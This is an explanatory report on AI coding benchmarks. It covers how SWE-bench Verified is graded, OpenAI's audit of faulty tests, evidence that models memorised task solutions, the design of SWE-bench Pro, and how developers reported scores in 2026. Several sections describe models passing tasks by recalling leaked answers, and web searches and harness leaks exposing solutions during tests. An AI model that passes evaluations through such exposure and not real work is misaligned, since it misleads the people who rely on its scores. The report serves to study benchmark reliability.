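# The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro in 2026, and what came after it

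## What was SWE-bench Verified, and why did OpenAI stop reporting it?

SWE-bench Verified is a test of how well AI models repair software. It contains 500 tasks, each a real bug report or feature request from the history of a public Python project. A model solves a task when its code change passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 with the researchers who had built SWE-bench, the larger test from which the tasks were drawn. Scores on it soon became a standard part of new model launches.

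On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting that figure and asked other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed had faulty checks, and some of the answers had been in the models' training data. OpenAI advised developers to report SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI, but withdrew that advice less than five months later. Both complaints about the older test go back to how its makers built and graded the tasks.

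### How a task works

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository on the hosting site GitHub. A user who finds a bug reports it there by opening an issue. A developer who fixes the bug submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests to confirm the fix. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into an exam. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each project's tests before and after the fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

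The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. The snapshot averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, so finding the faulty code is a large part of the work. The model then writes a code change, or patch. It does not see the tests that will grade its work or the gold patch, which is the original human-written fix and edits about 33 lines on average.

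The grader applies the model's patch to the snapshot and runs two kinds of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests come from the original pull request. They fail on the broken code and pass once the gold patch is in place, so they check whether the model fixed the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, so they check whether the model broke anything else. A single failure in either set fails the task. The resolve rate, the score developers report when they launch a model, is the share of tasks whose hidden tests all pass on one attempt.

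A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra, shows this working well. Its issue reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The hidden test calls the function on that input and checks that it returns the right expression, so any sensible repair passes. But the developer wrote the test to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others that would have worked, and much of the later trouble comes from tests written this way.

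A score also depends on the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and limits on turns, time and cost. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, cites scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o of 23% with one harness and 33.2% with another. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 57.6% for a version of its R1 model that reached only 33% with Epoch AI's tools.

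### From 1,699 tasks to 500

Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best of the first scores in 2023, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. Hardly anyone paid attention to the test until the startup Cognition launched its coding agent Devin with a SWE-bench score, according to *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, Latent Space's podcast interview with the test's co-creator John Yang. By August 2024 the best agents had reached 20%.

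OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track the risks of models that act on their own, and it noticed that some failures were not the models' fault. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. A user filed an issue reporting that a function ignored its `copy` argument. In the discussion of the pull request, which the model cannot read, the developers decided to retire the argument. The hidden test therefore requires a deprecation warning with exact wording, but the issue doesn't mention a warning.

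To remove such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. With other problems included, OpenAI discarded 68.3%, which left roughly 540 tasks. To reach 500, it kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and drew the rest at random.

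GPT-4o resolved 16% of the tasks in the original test and 33.2% of those in the screened one. Some of this gain came from a shift towards easier tasks. But resolve rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The resulting test was fairly narrow. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks, and more than four hours for only three of them. Brand and Denain found that nearly half of the 500 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. All of this code had been public for years before the models in question existed. OpenAI warned at launch that models trained on internet text were likely to be contaminated, meaning exposed during training to the tasks or solutions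 on which they would later be tested.

None of this slowed the test's spread, and by March 2026 *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) was calling it the de facto standard for coding ability. Some scores reported at model launches did not cover all 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that some tasks would not run reliably on every developer's machines, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Counting OpenAI's 23 missing tasks as failures would lower a score of 75% to between 71% and 72%.

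Discrepancies of that size matter little when scores range from 2% to 50%, but they matter a good deal when all the leading models have similar scores near the top, as they did by early 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points below its predecessor, a difference of half a task. On 500 tasks with a score near 80%, the statistical uncertainty from the choice of tasks alone is about 1.8 points. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that top scores are so close to the achievable maximum that the test no longer separates models. Whether 80.9% was close to the maximum depends on how many of the remaining tasks a model could fairly be expected to solve.

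### The audit of 138 tasks

OpenAI ran o3, one of its older reasoning models, on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault that any of them reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human.

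The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was overly strict tests, which OpenAI at the time called "narrow". Such a test requires an implementation detail that the task never stated. One example is pylint-4551, a task from the Python code checker pylint. The issue reports that pylint's diagram generator ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer fixed this with a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name. If a model writes an equally good helper under another name, the test file fails with an import error before it checks any behaviour.

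Another 18.8% had what OpenAI called "wide" tests, which check for functionality that the description leaves out. These tasks could equally be said to have underspecified prompts. In sympy-18199, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description includes only one of them, that the function misses the root zero in certain cases, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue in the description but failed the tests for the other two.

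The remaining 5.1% had various other problems. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI, reports 49 tasks with narrow tests and 26 with wide ones. The other 7 bring the total to 82 flawed tasks.

Each of these tasks got past three reviewers in 2024. In the interview, Watkins explains that a fault is much easier to spot when reviewers can compare a capable model's best attempt with the tests. Few such attempts existed in 2024. The rule of discarding a task on one bad rating could not help when none of the three reviewers noticed the fault.

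### What the numbers do and do not imply

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, which is the benchmark's noise ceiling. The best reported score was 80.9%, 2.7 points or about 13 tasks below that ceiling, so by this estimate the benchmark had almost no room left to measure improvement.

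The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those 138 because a strong model kept failing them, and since faulty tests cause failures, the group was likely to contain a high share of faulty tasks. OpenAI's audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so the 16.4% includes only the faults it found among the hard ones.

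Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, later had two language models read the description and hidden tests of all 500 tasks. They flagged a task when both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail its tests. On tasks where earlier evidence had already settled whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. In total it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best public submissions had resolved, and 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had resolved. So the true share of tasks with overly strict tests is probably somewhat above OpenAI's 16.4% and far below 59%.

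Aggarwal and Hu also tested their flags by running code. They had a model loosen the suspect test requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests for these tasks, and 61% now passed. Loosening a test also lets some wrong patches through. When they had tests loosened in the same way for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of failed patches that were correct, though the gap between the two figures is hard to explain unless many of them were.

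Earlier estimates of the error rate had been lower. In June 2025, Brand and Denain manually examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They put the error rate for the whole test between 5% and 10%. According to Latent Space, the creators of the original SWE-bench still put the highest achievable score between 87% and 95% when OpenAI made its decision.

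OpenAI found that the flawed tests reject correct fixes. These false negatives push scores down. A second misreading, in an April 2026 explainer on the website CodeSOTA, is that the flawed tests would miss the bug, so a model could pass without fixing anything.

SWE-bench Verified has false positives, which are wrong solutions that pass because low-coverage tests check too little. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find them because it examined tasks that a model had failed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for half of the 500 tasks, aimed at code that the original tests never reached and at plausible but wrong patches. The new tests rejected about one in five patches that had previously passed, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. *TestJack* (2026) reviewed 805 passing runs individually and refuted 61, which lowered the resolve rate from 80.5% to 74.4%. The gap between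 these results shows how much the correction depends on the auditor's standard for a wrong patch, and new tests can be too strict, as some of the original ones were. A score of 80% in early 2026 was therefore raised by wrong patches that passed and lowered by correct patches that failed, and neither effect had been measured well.

The 83.6% is not a hard limit either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports a score of 93.9%, or about 469 tasks. Even if the model solved all 418 tasks outside OpenAI's list, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks on it. A model might pass a flawed task by guessing the missing detail from the project's conventions, as a careful developer sometimes would, or it might have already seen the answer.

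### The evidence of contamination

OpenAI's investigation had started with this question, when it noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for by name. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and includes a prediction that hidden tests will check the new behaviour. Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1.

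This is good evidence that the model drew on training data, but not quite evidence that it had memorised the benchmark. Django's release notes are public, and any programmer who has used version 4.1 may know about `edit_only`. But the task asks the model to work as if that version did not exist yet, so knowledge of the project's later history, which is useful in ordinary programming, reveals the answer here.

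It also makes the ceiling harder to calculate. Suppose that all 31 tasks are among the 82 flawed ones, and that a model with the top score of 80.9% had passed the same 31. It would then have solved about 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%, leaving about 45 for a better model to solve. If it had passed none of the flawed tasks, the same score would mean that it had solved nearly 97% of the sound ones. When asked in the interview for the real ceiling, Watkins answered that it was hard to say and thought it quite possible that models had already reached the score they would get without contamination.

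OpenAI then tested systematically for contamination. For every task in the benchmark, it had GPT-5 question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task's identification number, description, gold patch and hidden tests. It had 15 turns to try different prompts, adapting to the replies, to get the other model to reveal details that could only have come from its training. After each turn, a judge model graded the reply on a scale from no contamination to strong contamination. Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5's questions had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

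All three models produced strong cases. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the number of a Django task about usernames and returned the corrected pattern for valid names, along with the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method behind a task from the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a code comment from the original change word for word. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of the issue text and reproduced the new condition in a Django login function.

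OpenAI describes this last reply as the exact gold patch, but the model's recall was incomplete. It reproduced the condition exactly but placed it above the lines that check for a username under a custom field name, whereas the gold patch places it below them. In that position, the condition would reject some legitimate logins.

The transcripts show that each of the three models had seen at least some of the tasks or their solutions in training, since it is very hard to explain how else a model could produce the right line of code from only a task number. They do not show how much this exposure raised the models' scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks produced strong cases, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned might have worked out the same fix unaided. OpenAI also wrote that models that had seen the problems were more likely to solve them, but gave no figure. Its stronger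 conclusion, that gains on the test increasingly reflected exposure, is plausible for the flawed tasks, where an unstated name is easier to remember than to deduce, but it goes beyond the published evidence for the rest of the test.

Anthropic, by contrast, kept reporting scores. *SWE Atlas* (2026) says that for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic screened the tasks for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspect ones from its headline numbers. This helps to the extent that the screen catches memorised tasks, but it is hard to detect when a model has learned the idea behind a solution without its wording.

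### How much was exposure worth?

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure how many tasks were contaminated. They first gave each model the beginnings of distinctive code snippets from a repository and counted how often it completed them exactly, which indicates whether the repository was in its training data. They then checked whether the fix for each task was still present in the repository at the model's training cutoff. They counted a task as contaminated if it met both conditions. For most of the ten best submissions on the public leaderboard, 174 of the 500 tasks were uncontaminated by this measure.

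The resolve rates of those ten submissions were 5% to 12% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks. The top entry fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. The drop was more than 20% for tasks of one to four hours, though at most 25 clean tasks of that length remained. The drop was smaller for newer models, falling from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for the best 2025 model.

Even the modest figures for recent models may be too high, because the clean tasks are harder on average. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8% of the full test and 14% of the clean part. If the top entry had solved tasks in each difficulty class at its usual rate, the change in the mix alone would have lowered its score to about 76.3%. That accounts for about 2.5 of the 4.1 points it lost and leaves less than 2 points for contamination. However, the method cannot detect a fix that a model saw in an older copy of the code if the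 fix later disappeared, so some of the clean tasks may be contaminated.

Another approach is to compare how a model performs on benchmark tasks and on similar material outside the benchmark. In an earlier study, which *Cross-Context Verification* cites, Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file that needed fixing from the issue text alone. The models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on outside repositories. The gap suggests memorization, but the outside repositories differ in other ways too. The 2024 reviewers had also selected the benchmark's issues for being clearly written, which could make the right file easier to identify.

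In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in October 2026 with tighter controls. They paired each benchmark task with another bug fix from the same repository, of similar date, length and complexity. They then dropped every pair in which either issue mentioned the file to be found, which removed nearly half of the pairs and left 100. GPT-4.1 had the right file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls, a gap of 10 points (95% confidence interval −3 to +23). For a DeepSeek model, the gap was 7 points (−7 to +21). Both models did better on the benchmark tasks, but both intervals include zero. The models may also have seen the controls, which were public code too, so the design could understate the effect of exposure.

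The same paper contains a wider audit of nine benchmark set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public site that compares AI agents. Yang and colleagues checked whether the answers in each set-up could have reached a model through its training data, a search during the test, or a leak in the harness. They could not rule out any of these 27 possible routes. In a trial with 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 7 of 40 web searches led directly to the solution and 23 led to part of it. They confirmed incidents in four of the nine set-ups, all of them leaks in the harness. For the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, they could neither confirm an incident nor rule one out from the available records.

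## What is SWE-bench Pro, and why did OpenAI recommend it?

SWE-bench Pro grades models the same way as SWE-bench Verified, but its tasks are longer and cover a wider range of projects and several programming languages. Scale AI released it on 19 September 2025, when the best models already scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In the paper that introduced it, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Deng, Da and colleagues predicted that the older test would give developers less and less useful feedback over the next 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the older test five months later.

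### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

The test has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, which Scale divided into three sets. Anyone can download the public set, which has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale keeps these tasks private so it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases, and Scale publishes scores on it but not the code. Some of these codebases belonged to companies that Scale had acquired or that its employees had founded, and Scale bought others from startups.

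The repositories were chosen to limit contamination. All the open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues reasoned that companies with proprietary models would keep such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble. Django, the source of nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, has a permissive licence, so companies don't have the same reason to exclude it.

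However, a copyleft licence only deters training on the code and doesn't prevent it, because a web crawler can copy copyleft code from GitHub as easily as any other code. Deng and colleagues wrote that the code was unlikely to be in training data. Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), went further and promised "code that models have not yet seen", which is a fair description only of the commercial set. Scale keeps the held-out tasks private, but they come from public repositories. If a model did much better on the public set than on the held-out set, that would suggest tuning to the published tasks, but a model that had trained on all the repositories could do well on both.

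### Longer tasks in four languages

Deng and colleagues found that 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, almost a third, need only one or two lines changed. They excluded such small edits from SWE-bench Pro, where every task requires changing at least 10 lines. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. A summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 12 lines and one file as typical of existing benchmarks. A few very large changes may raise the 107.4-line average well above the length of most patches. Only about 20 to 30 tasks in the public set change more than 500 lines.

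The tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. They include bug fixes, new features, security updates, performance work and user interface changes, in consumer applications, business software and developer tools. Scale also limited each project to about 100 tasks. The public set averages 66 tasks per repository, so skill with one framework helps much less than it does on SWE-bench Verified. The commercial set averages only 15. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that widely used languages such as Java, C++ and Rust were underrepresented.

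### How Scale wrote and checked the tasks

Scale built SWE-bench Pro from commits, the saved changes that make up a repository's history, whereas SWE-bench used pull requests that resolved an issue. Scale looked for pairs of consecutive commits in which the later one fixed a bug or added a feature and also added new tests. The new tests had to fail on the earlier version of the code and pass on the later one. The rest of the change became the gold patch.

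This method finds many more candidate tasks, but a commit often has no proper description. One original commit message was only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". Scale's writers turned it into a full issue about a contact importer that rejects files in version 4.0 of the vCard address-book format. The issue gives steps to reproduce the problem and specifies that the importer must read the standard fields and ignore unknown ones.

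The writers then added a list of requirements describing the behaviour that the hidden tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, a requirement gives its wording. Where needed, they also added an interface section with the names, locations, inputs and outputs of the functions and classes that the tests use. These additions address the faults that OpenAI later documented in SWE-bench Verified. For pylint-4551, an interface section would have given the name of the helper function that the tests use, `get_annotation`.

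Scale kept the original developers' tests unmodified but removed some of them. It ran each set of tests three times and dropped any test that gave inconsistent results. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant to the task description or too broad for it, and dropped the whole task if none remained. An overly strict test could therefore stay as long as the description disclosed the detail it required. If the description's writers missed such a detail, a correct patch could still fail.

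Deng and colleagues listed two related limitations. A correct solution might not pass the original tests, and the added detail might make the tasks too prescriptive, since real engineers often have to work out what a vague request means.

### One task from description to grading

One public task shows both the benefit and the drawback of the added detail. It comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every published book. According to the task description, a component called BookWorm gets information about books from Amazon and the database ISBNdb. When these sources have little or nothing on a book, Open Library's record is incomplete. The model has to add Google Books as a fallback.

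The description's success criteria require BookWorm to look up a book by its 13-digit ISBN and copy the title, authors, publisher, page count and other available fields into the right places. BookWorm should also handle missing fields and return no result if Google Books finds no match or more than one.

The interface section, which comes next, specifies three functions in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`. `fetch_google_book` takes an ISBN and returns the raw response from Google Books, or `None` if the request fails. `process_google_book` converts that response into an Open Library record, and `stage_from_google_books` adds the record to a batch for import. The tests rely on these names, which a model could hardly have guessed.

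The interface section also lists two classes that the description doesn't mention, `BaseLookupWorker` and `AmazonLookupWorker`, because the original developer reorganised the Amazon lookups in the same commit. The entry for the Amazon class specifies that it should process up to 10 identifiers at a time. Without these entries, a model could add Google Books correctly and still fail because it hadn't changed the Amazon code. But they also remove a large part of the difficulty of a change this size, which is deciding how to organise the code.

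The model then works in a container, an environment with the project's dependencies installed. It searches the repository, edits files, runs commands and submits a patch, and the grader runs the hidden tests on the result. If the patch handles every field correctly but returns an empty record where a test requires `None`, the model fails the task.

### The first results

For the first results, Deng and colleagues ran all the models in SWE-agent, an open-source harness, with the same prompt and a limit of 200 turns.

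| Model | Public set (731 tasks) | Commercial set (276 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| SWE-smith-32B | 6.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | not reported |

GPT-5 had the highest score on the public set, but it solved only four more tasks than Claude Opus 4.1. An early version of Scale AI's leaderboard lists a margin of error of about 3 points for both scores, so the two models were effectively tied. Claude Opus 4.1 came first on the commercial set by about eight tasks, which is also too small a lead to be strong evidence that it was the better model.

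All five models that Scale ran on both sets scored lower on the commercial set, and Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by nearly half. Deng and colleagues attributed the drop to the greater complexity of business codebases. In its announcement, Scale instead treated it as a sign of how well models generalise to unseen code. If Scale is right, familiarity with the code was helping models on the public set, despite its copyleft licences.

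The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. On some public repositories every model scored below 10%, while on others some models scored above 50%. A different selection of projects could therefore produce a gap of this size without any contamination.

### Why the agents failed

Deng and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify why each attempt failed. It read the last 20 turns of the attempt and chose one cause from a fixed list. In earlier research on SWE-agent, automated judgements of this kind agreed with human ones 87% of the time.

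Claude Opus 4.1 submitted a patch in 74% of its failed attempts. The judge attributed about half of those failures to a wrong solution and a third to syntax errors. GPT-5 submitted nothing in 63% of its failures, almost always because of trouble with the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 often ran out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or kept rereading files without making changes.

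So a large part of GPT-5's low score reflects how it handled this harness rather than whether it could have written the code. GPT-5 scored 41.8% when Scale later ran it with looser limits on turns and cost.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. The analysis covers 920 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.1, but the model had solved 166 of the 731 public tasks, which leaves only 565 it failed. The analysis must include repeated attempts or tasks from outside the final public set.

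A more serious limitation is that the judge had to attribute each failure to the agent, even if a test had rejected a correct patch. Its ten categories included a wrong solution, a missed edge case and a misunderstood task, but not an unfair test or an incomplete description. Its prompt contained the problem statement and the agent's last actions, but not the hidden tests.

### Why OpenAI recommended it

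OpenAI used SWE-bench Pro for months before recommending it to others. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published on 11 December, reports that the model scored 55.6% on the public set of SWE-bench Pro and 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, no longer includes SWE-bench Verified in its results table. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro 18 days later.

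In the Latent Space interview, Olivia Watkins first said that the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were bigger and harder than the mostly short ones in SWE-bench Verified. Scores were also much further from the maximum, which left room to measure progress. Watkins added that SWE-bench Pro was more varied, with many repositories, several languages and more kinds of problem.

Latent Space called OpenAI's endorsement charitable rather than self-serving, because OpenAI was "not even close" to the best score and even Gemini 3 did better. That matches the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, which lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 45.9%, Gemini 3 Pro at 43.3%, GPT-5.2-Codex at 41.0% and GPT-5.2 at 29.9%.

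OpenAI led by its own figures and had described both its December and February results as the best yet. It did not lead on Scale's leaderboard, though GPT-5.2-Codex was close enough to the two models above it that the margins of error overlap. The two companies had run GPT-5.2 under different conditions, and OpenAI's score was almost 26 points higher than Scale's.

Those figures also suggest that room to improve did not guarantee visible progress. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8%, against 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, a difference of about three tasks.

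### How strong was the evidence on contamination?

The February post focuses on contamination. OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro with the same method it had used on SWE-bench Verified. It found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and less severe than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. Watkins described the findings more mildly, as very light evidence that a couple of models might know one or two of the source repositories.

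OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or any transcripts for SWE-bench Pro, so outsiders could not check how large the difference was. The difference is plausible because SWE-bench Verified had been public for a year and a half and came from some of the most discussed Python projects in the world. SWE-bench Pro was five months old, and the models OpenAI was testing had had little opportunity to train on the benchmark itself.

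The absence of complete gold patches is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the fixes in SWE-bench Pro are much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified. Some of the fixes that models recited from Verified were only a line or two long. Reproducing 107 lines across four files without an error is far harder, even for a model that has seen them. A model could also remember the original developer's approach, which might be enough to help it, without being able to repeat the code. OpenAI's finding that even partial recall was rare is more useful.

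Any advantage SWE-bench Pro had in avoiding contamination was also likely to shrink. OpenAI recommended the public set, which developers can run themselves, rather than the commercial set, which has the strongest protection against contamination. The public tasks were already available for download, and OpenAI warned in the same post that benchmarks and solutions posted publicly can end up in training data.

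OpenAI called SWE-bench Pro "not perfect" and recommended it only until new, uncontaminated evaluations were ready. It was building some of these itself. In the interview, Mia Glaese said that SWE-bench Pro would eventually stop being the right benchmark and that the field would have to find harder and more representative problems.

### Had OpenAI audited the tests?

Nothing in the February post shows that OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro's tests the way it had checked those of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI described a detailed review of SWE-bench Verified by engineers, but reported only a contamination check for SWE-bench Pro. That check looks for what models have memorized and cannot detect a test that rejects correct code. Watkins did not give fairer tests as a reason in the interview either.

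Readers could easily have assumed otherwise. OpenAI explained how faulty tests had distorted scores on SWE-bench Verified, then wrote that it had "incorporated these findings into our recent evaluation efforts". It mentioned its move to SWE-bench Pro in the next sentence.

Scale knew about the problem of unstated names and had written the interface sections to solve it, which gave some reason to expect fairer tests in SWE-bench Pro. But many faults in SWE-bench Verified had survived human review, partly because its reviewers had few strong model attempts to compare with the tests. Scale's reviewers probably had the same disadvantage, since the best model solved fewer than a quarter of the public tasks when Scale released the benchmark.

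The missing audit also weakened the argument that models had room to improve on SWE-bench Pro. A score of 56.8% is 43 points short of 100%, but a model can be expected to improve only up to the noise ceiling, which OpenAI did not estimate in February. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the company had "since performed a similar audit" of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

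## Which developers reported SWE-bench Pro in their model launches?

OpenAI had already switched from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro by 23 February, when it advised other developers to do the same. Google probably adopted SWE-bench Pro a few days before that. Anthropic was reporting SWE-bench Pro by April but still reported SWE-bench Verified too.

The table covers eight models that these three companies released between December 2025 and April 2026. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test most often reported alongside SWE-bench Pro, measures how well a model does multi-step work on a computer's command line.

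| Release date | Model | Developer | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Other coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 55.6% | 80.0% | SWE-Lancer 74.6% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 56.8% | not reported | Terminal-Bench 2.0 77.3% |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 53.4% | 80.8% | Terminal-Bench 2.0 65.4% |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 54.2% | 80.6% | Terminal-Bench 2.0 68.5% |
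| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 57.7% | not reported | Terminal-Bench 2.0 75.1% |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 77.8% | 93.9% | Terminal-Bench 2.0 82.0%, SWE-bench Multilingual 87.3%, SWE-bench Multimodal 59.0% |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 64.3% | 87.6% | Terminal-Bench 2.0 69.4% |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 58.6% | not reported | Terminal-Bench 2.0 82.7%, Expert-SWE 73.1% |

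The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a comparison that Anthropic published on 7 April in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore had a SWE-bench Pro score for Opus 4.6 by April, but the comparison doesn't establish that it reported one in February. The developers ran their tests with different harnesses, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

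### Who moved before the advice?

OpenAI was the first developer to report SWE-bench Pro in a model launch, with GPT-5.2 in December. Its launch post has a chart for SWE-bench Pro but covers SWE-bench Verified in one sentence, with the note "not plotted". OpenAI wrote that the newer test covers more languages and "aims to be more contamination-resistant, challenging, diverse, and industrially relevant". VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here* quotes Max Schwarzer of OpenAI making the same case in almost the same words. Neither statement mentions hidden tests that reject correct code, which was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave against SWE-bench Verified in February.

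OpenAI may have reported SWE-bench Pro because it could announce a new record there but not on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% on Verified, behind the 80.9% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November. But that gap was only four or five tasks out of 500, so a developer with no interest in the ranking would also have had reason to look for a test that separated the models better.

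The evidence for Google is a single score in Anthropic's card, 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), the competitors' figures in that card came from each company's own published materials, so the score is Google's own. Epoch AI dates the model to 19 February. If Google published the score at launch, it adopted SWE-bench Pro four days before OpenAI recommended it. Google also had a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.6% for the model, but this can't count as rejecting OpenAI's recommendation, which came after the launch.

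### Why did Anthropic report both?

Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview six weeks after OpenAI's recommendation, with scores for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Nine days later, Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 and again reported both scores. The launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, does not explain why Anthropic reports several versions of SWE-bench or mention OpenAI's recommendation.

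Anthropic would have needed SWE-bench Pro anyway to compare its models with OpenAI's, because OpenAI had published no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's comparison has a dash in place of that score. SWE-bench Pro was the only version of SWE-bench in the comparison with a score for all three companies' models. Once one large developer had dropped SWE-bench Verified, its rivals had a reason to report SWE-bench Pro whether or not they agreed with the criticism of the older test.

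Keeping the older test also let readers compare a new Claude model with earlier ones. Anthropic's three models ranked in the same order on both tests. Opus 4.7 scored 6.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 10.9 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Mythos Preview scored 13.1 and 24.4 points higher than Opus 4.6, respectively. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were practically tied on both tests.

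SWE-bench Verified could still distinguish between models that were far enough apart, but it is harder to tell what the extra points meant. Noqta (2026) reports a score of 87.6% for Opus 4.7, or about 438 of the 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 20 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit had found flawed. Part of its improvement over Opus 4.6 could have come from those tasks.

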